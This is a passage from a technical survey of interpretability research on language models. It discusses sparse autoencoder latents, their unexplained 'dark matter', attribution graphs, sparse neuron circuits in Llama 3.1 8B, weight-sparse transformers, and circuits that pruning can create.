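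The label is wrong, but the percentages don't measure how many latents are polysemantic. A latent for nouns, or for a text's language, should respond equally to both senses of "bank", and it would count as blending them. Ait Hou and Hwa describe such latents as specific to a word's form, but a latent that responds to 232 words and half of all inputs can't be that specific. It looks more like a general signal that the SAE has failed to break down.

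Latents like that one supply a disproportionate share of an SAE's activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure a latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Zhang and Wang report that the most dominant latents are less interpretable than the rest and more often have near-duplicates.

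Most scores hide this because they weight every latent equally. If ten latents out of 10,000 were unreadable and supplied the typical share of activation, the SAE would be 99.9% readable by count but only about 92% readable by activation. Anyone analyzing a particular prompt would run into those ten constantly. But a large activation doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, so a latent's share of activation is only a rough guide to how much the model depends on it.

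### What the latents leave out

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its dark matter. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how it shrinks as SAEs grow. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report their formula for the share of variance that an SAE with *n* latents fails to explain:

0.186 + 2.708 · *n*^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%, however many latents are added. Gao and colleagues had found a similar floor for GPT-4. The floor is extrapolated beyond the SAEs that anyone trained, so it may not hold for larger ones or for other methods.

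The part of the activations that SAEs miss is partly predictable. Engels and colleagues used a simple linear formula on the layer's activations to explain 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, and they could also predict part of its direction. Large SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones, so many of the failures remain as SAEs grow. They suggest that some of the missing activity is dense, meaning that it is spread over many directions at once on most inputs, so a method that looks for sparse features will leave it out.

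Some features may also need more than one dimension, as Bricken and colleagues suspected. Engels and colleagues found that several models represent the days of the week and the months as points on a circle. An SAE can represent a circle only with several latents, each covering part of it, and a list of those latents wouldn't reveal the circle. This evidence is disputed too, because Prieto and colleagues (2026) got a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

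The share of variance in the dark matter does not show how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output. An SAE that Braun and colleagues (2024) trained to preserve the output and later activations used two latents for it. Conversely, in a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, a component with only about 6% to 7% of the variance in a model's representation of a concept had far more influence on the model's answers than the rest of the representation. So an SAE that misses 20% of the variance could be leaving out almost nothing that matters or something essential.

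### Latents against simpler methods

In 2025 several groups tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers built on latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. The comparison covered conditions where readable latents might be expected to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The latents did worse on average in every condition, though they did better on some datasets. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detecting concepts and steering a model's output towards them. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs were not competitive with prompting, further training or simple supervised directions. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a progress update titled *Negative Results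 for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

These comparisons are limited evidence about whether latents match the network's features. A probe learns from labelled examples of the tested concept. If the network doesn't represent that concept as a single feature, a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it and could lose to the probe. The comparisons do weaken the practical case for SAEs, because detecting and steering known concepts were among the main uses people hoped SAEs would have.

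One defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts researchers haven't thought of. A probe has to be trained for a chosen concept, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidates from unlabelled data. Another SAE would produce a different list, but for this purpose that matters little if researchers then test each candidate independently. Failing to find a concept doesn't show that the network lacks it, because absorption, rare features and dark matter can all hide concepts that the network represents and uses.

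### Tracing computation

The other defence is that latents make it possible to follow a computation from layer to layer. SAEs are awkward for this, because the path from a latent in one layer to a latent in the next runs through an MLP, whose effect depends on which neurons the input has switched on. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) therefore used transcoders, which have the same sparse form as an SAE but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. The strength of the link between two transcoder latents is the same for every input. It is the dot product of the earlier latent's output direction with the weights that detect the later latent. If the dot product is 0.5 and the earlier latent is active at 3, it adds 1.5 to the later latent's input.

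In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs on this principle. Their transcoders have latents that read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the graph shows which latents were active and how much each contributed to others and to the answer, with the attention patterns treated as fixed. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Because they are included, the graph always reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

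The key quantity is how much passes through the error nodes. Shi and colleagues report it for an 18-layer model and 10 million latents, and also for transcoders that write to only one layer.

| Measure | One layer each | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| share of direct input to nodes that comes from latents, not errors | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| average number of steps in a path | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| share of influence on paths free of error nodes | 0.37 | 0.61 |

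The large improvement in the last row comes mostly from shorter paths. If a path avoids error nodes with probability 0.78 at each of 3.7 steps, it avoids them altogether with probability 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. With 0.80 and 2.3 steps, the result is about 0.60. Both are close to the measured values. The individual steps are hardly better explained than before, and in the better version 39% of the influence still runs through error nodes, which nobody has interpreted.

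Marks and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with circuits of SAE latents in Pythia-70M. The model's performance collapsed when they removed the error nodes in the residual stream. According to Shi and colleagues, such results show that the latents and errors together can stand in for the model, which supports functional substitution but not mechanistic faithfulness.

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was their own judgement and difficult to quantify. A successful graph is more informative than a list of readable latents because it shows a possible route from the prompt to the answer, which researchers can test by changing the latents along the way. But it does not explain why attention moved information where it did, so it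 covers only part of the computation.

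## 2025–2026: Neurons return as units of analysis

A graph of neurons doesn't need the error nodes that attribution graphs do, because neurons are part of the model itself, while transcoders only approximate it. Most researchers had still avoided neurons when tracing a computation, because they expected each one to have too many meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested that expectation and found circuits of neurons as small as circuits of SAE latents.

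### Before and after the output projection

In the MLPs of many current language models, each neuron multiplies a weighted sum of the layer's input by a second weighted sum of the same input passed through SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The product is the neuron's activation, which can be negative. The layer then multiplies its activations by a matrix called the output projection and adds the result to the residual stream.

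Earlier circuit studies that compared latents with "neurons" had used the numbers that come out of this projection. By the strict definition those numbers are not neurons, and a change in one neuron can alter all of them. Suppose a layer has three neurons, E, F and G, and its two output coordinates are E + F − G and E − F + 2G. If changing the subject of a sentence from singular to plural raises F from 0 to 3 and leaves E and G unchanged, the two outputs change by 3 and −3.

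Arora and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model Meta released in 2024. Each of its 32 layers has 14,336 neurons and writes to 4,096 coordinates, so changing one neuron can affect all 4,096. Arora and colleagues suspect that neurons give smaller circuits because MLP activations, unlike MLP outputs, have a privileged basis.

### How attribution scores pick neurons

The main test used subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers measured *m*, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They paired each sentence with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural.

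Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so the researchers estimated each neuron's contribution. The estimate, called an attribution score, is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences multiplied by the effect of a small change in activation on *m*. If a neuron is at 5 for "The parents" and at 1 for "The parent", and raising it by 1 raises *m* by 0.3, its score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

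A small change may have a different effect at 1 than at 5. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the effect over several points between them, and the researchers used ten. They compared this with a method called RelP, which calculates the effect only once, in a simplified copy of the model. The copy keeps the attention patterns, the normalization and the curved part of SiLU fixed at their values for the sentence in question. The only nonlinear step left is the multiplication inside each neuron. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, its activation is 6, but the calculation attributes 6 to each number, or 12 in total. RelP halves these amounts so that they add up to 6.

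The researchers used the simplified copy only to rank the neurons. They took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it in the original model, on sentences they had not used for the ranking.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit should be enough to produce the behaviour, and the model should fail without it. Two measures test this:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

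completeness = (*m*(rest) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m*(model) is the value of *m* for the intact model. *m*(circuit) is its value with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation, *m*(rest) with everything inside the circuit held that way, and *m*(nothing) with both held that way. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

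Suppose the intact model scores 4, and the model with everything held at its average scores 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 0.85, completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1.

The second measure, completeness, detects redundancy. In the invented layer where neurons C and D both detect dogs and either is enough, a circuit containing only C is perfectly faithful. But the network does just as well without C, so completeness is 1, the worst possible value.

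### Results on agreement

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores, but SAE latents did somewhat better than neurons. RelP closed most of the gap between neurons and SAE latents. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counted as two nodes, so the number of distinct neurons could be smaller.

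The comparison was fair to the SAEs because the researchers let the SAE's error term join the circuit whenever its score was high enough. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models and when they ranked neurons without the partner sentences. All of these results concern one grammatical task with four sentence patterns.

The connections are harder to reduce to a small set than the neurons. The researchers started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed the weakest connections. The pruned graph reached a faithfulness above 0.8 with about 100,000 connections left, far more than a person can read. A short list of neurons is therefore only part of an explanation of the computation.

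### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers two-step questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B the same kind of question. They kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens.

This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers then chose by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups that match those found in Claude.

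| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| capital | 6 |
| state | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| say a capital | 4 |
| say Austin | 3 |

Multiplying the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single neuron in the group "say a capital" was enough, in most of 50 such questions, to make the model answer with the state ("Texas") instead of its capital.

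The interventions show that these neurons affect the answer and that a few carry identifiable steps. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because the neurons' descriptions fitted their account, and left 234 unexplained. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits because those neurons were active on every dataset and at many positions. SAEs have the same problem with latents that are almost always active.

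A small circuit is also weak evidence of what its neurons do elsewhere. In the sparsest toy network of 2022, ten features shared five neurons, and each feature had its own pair. A circuit for any one feature would need only two neurons to score perfectly, even though each of those neurons also serves three other features. The Dallas circuit contains hints of this. One of its two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one of its "say Austin" neurons is about words that end in "un". Both neurons help produce "Austin" on this question, but nobody could have predicted that from the neurons alone.

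Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions, and note that their code could be faster. In a follow-up, they built an automated pipeline for describing such circuits.

### Describing neurons automatically

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, too many to interpret by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed an automatic method for describing the neurons of a smaller model, and Cunningham and colleagues later applied it to SAE latents. Choi and colleagues refined the method in 2024. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and a model trained to simulate neurons picked the one that best predicted the activations. They described positive and negative activations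 separately, because the two often have different triggers.

Arora and colleagues used these descriptions, and their own experiment on addition shows how much the descriptions can miss. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that track the last digit of the answer. For every digit, they found at least one neuron whose attribution score separated sums with that last digit from the rest, with an accuracy measure of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For some neurons, a low score was the signal. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no obvious use in decimal addition, and found none.

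None of the descriptions of the last-digit neurons mentions this role. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, but its description is about the word "and" before a list. One of the best neurons for sums ending in 7 has a description about years, with 2017 and 1797 as examples.

The second description comes close. A neuron that responds to both 2017 and 19 + 8 could be responding to numbers ending in 7, in which case it has one meaning and a label that is too narrow. The neuron with the word "and" is harder to judge. A bad description can therefore make a neuron look more mixed than it is, or hide a second meaning. Similarly, a neuron in the subject-verb circuit was described as responding to "words indicating qualities or categories", but when the researchers read its strongest examples, they found plural nouns in several languages.

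### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used an automatically scored test of how well people could tell apart the examples that activate different units. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on examples from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range. A neuron's weaker activations formed several coherent groups, as one would expect if it had several meanings.

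This agrees with the warning from work on BERT about top examples, but the weak activations may matter less than you would expect from how many there are. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 50 or so strongest activations per token in an MLP and set the rest to zero. This alone badly damaged the model. After they trained one linear map to correct the layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with a transcoder, although the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders capture therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

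They also found that many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. They counted a latent as a neuron feature if its input and output weights both had a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these latents were a small share of the dictionary but usually accounted for about half of all activations in late layers. In the late layers of the largest Gemma model (27 billion parameters), they accounted for 83%. Early layers had almost none.

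Transcoder latents that copied a neuron were active only about a third as often as that neuron. Transcoders thus seem to keep a neuron's strong activations and drop the weak ones, which would make the latents look cleaner than the neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn. Their results support this best for small transcoders. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred in a second training run, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million latents, about 22,000 recurred, but only 48% were neuron features. So wide transcoders also learn other directions consistently, and nobody knows what most of these are.

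Neurons also fail at some things that latents do well. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for the unit that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the best latent contained the phrase in 76% of cases. For neurons the figure was close to zero, even though the chosen neurons separated the phrases from other text almost perfectly by the usual measure. This fits the evidence from Pythia that phrase detection is spread over neurons that do many other things. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs and so has far more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20%.

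### Training with few weights

Researchers can also change the network to make its neurons readable. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many neurons. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

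The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that still did the task. They gave every node an on-off switch, held switched-off nodes at their average activation, and trained the switches to keep both errors and the number of active nodes low. On average, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well.

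The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If this is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The intact model did fail on long nested lists, and a stray open bracket in a comment could make it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense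 models of similar ability failed on long lists too. An explanation that predicts new mistakes has stronger support than one that only fits known examples, and the studies of latents have produced few such predictions.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Making a model sparser made it worse at predicting code, although a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more interpretable and better at prediction. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, some nodes had several meanings on ordinary code, outside the task being studied. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about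 a day of work.

### Circuits that pruning creates

A researcher later replicated the work on small models trained on simple stories and also found that weight-sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than dense ones. But further tests suggested that pruning can produce circuits the intact model does not use.

One test used a deliberately absurd task. After a phrase such as "when Rita went out," a model should continue with "she". The researcher instead pruned for a circuit that answered "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, a rule the model had never learned. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the normal task.

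Pruning can create a circuit for a behaviour that the intact model never shows, by deleting one of two neurons whose effects cancel. Suppose one neuron raises the score for "when" by 5 after a female name, and another lowers it by 5, so the two have no net effect in the intact model. A search that deletes the second neuron will find a one-neuron circuit that raises the score for "when" after female names.

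Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. One was active for male names in the intact model and for female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. In another test, the model had to pick a pronoun for the first of two people. The researcher pruned it 100 times on sentences in which the two had different genders, and 77 of the runs succeeded. Many of the resulting circuits always failed when the genders were the same, though the intact model was right 81% of the time. These circuits had apparently learned to choose the pronoun opposite to the gender of the second name.

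These tests mostly held deleted nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training makes a model easier to understand. Gao and colleagues had written that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which requires that replacing any supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on another input changes nothing. They had checked that deleting a circuit ruins the model's performance on its task. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because predictions based on it held in the intact model.

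The neuron circuits in Llama are less exposed to this problem because attribution scores rank neurons one at a time, and no search adjusts the set until it gives the right answer. But their high faithfulness scores were still measured with almost everything in the model held at its average, so an absurd task would be a useful control for them too.

### Keeping few neurons active

A milder constraint limits how many neurons can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on short children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the largest activations stay active for each token. They had a language model describe 100 neurons based on the examples that activated them most, then use the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active on new examples.

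| Model | Accuracy (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|
| dense, 256 neurons per layer | 0.565 |
| dense, same loss as the sparse model | 0.605 |
| dense, same width as the sparse model | 0.667 |
| eight active neurons per layer | 0.866 |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one with the same loss, a much smaller overhead than that of weight-sparse training. For 14 of 15 sentences, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word, and the median was 12. When a narrower dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. In this case, compression produced the polysemantic neurons, as the theory of superposition predicts. The model is a small one that writes children's stories, so these results may not hold for current language models.

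These results support only a narrower form of claim (a), that a person cannot read single neurons. In an ordinary language model, a person usually can't give one description that covers everything a neuron responds to, especially in the early layers, where phrases share neurons. But in later layers a person can often say what a neuron's strongest activations have in common, and can test what the neuron contributes to a particular answer. How far the claim holds also depends on training, because Korznikov and colleagues obtained mostly readable neurons by allowing fewer to be active at once.
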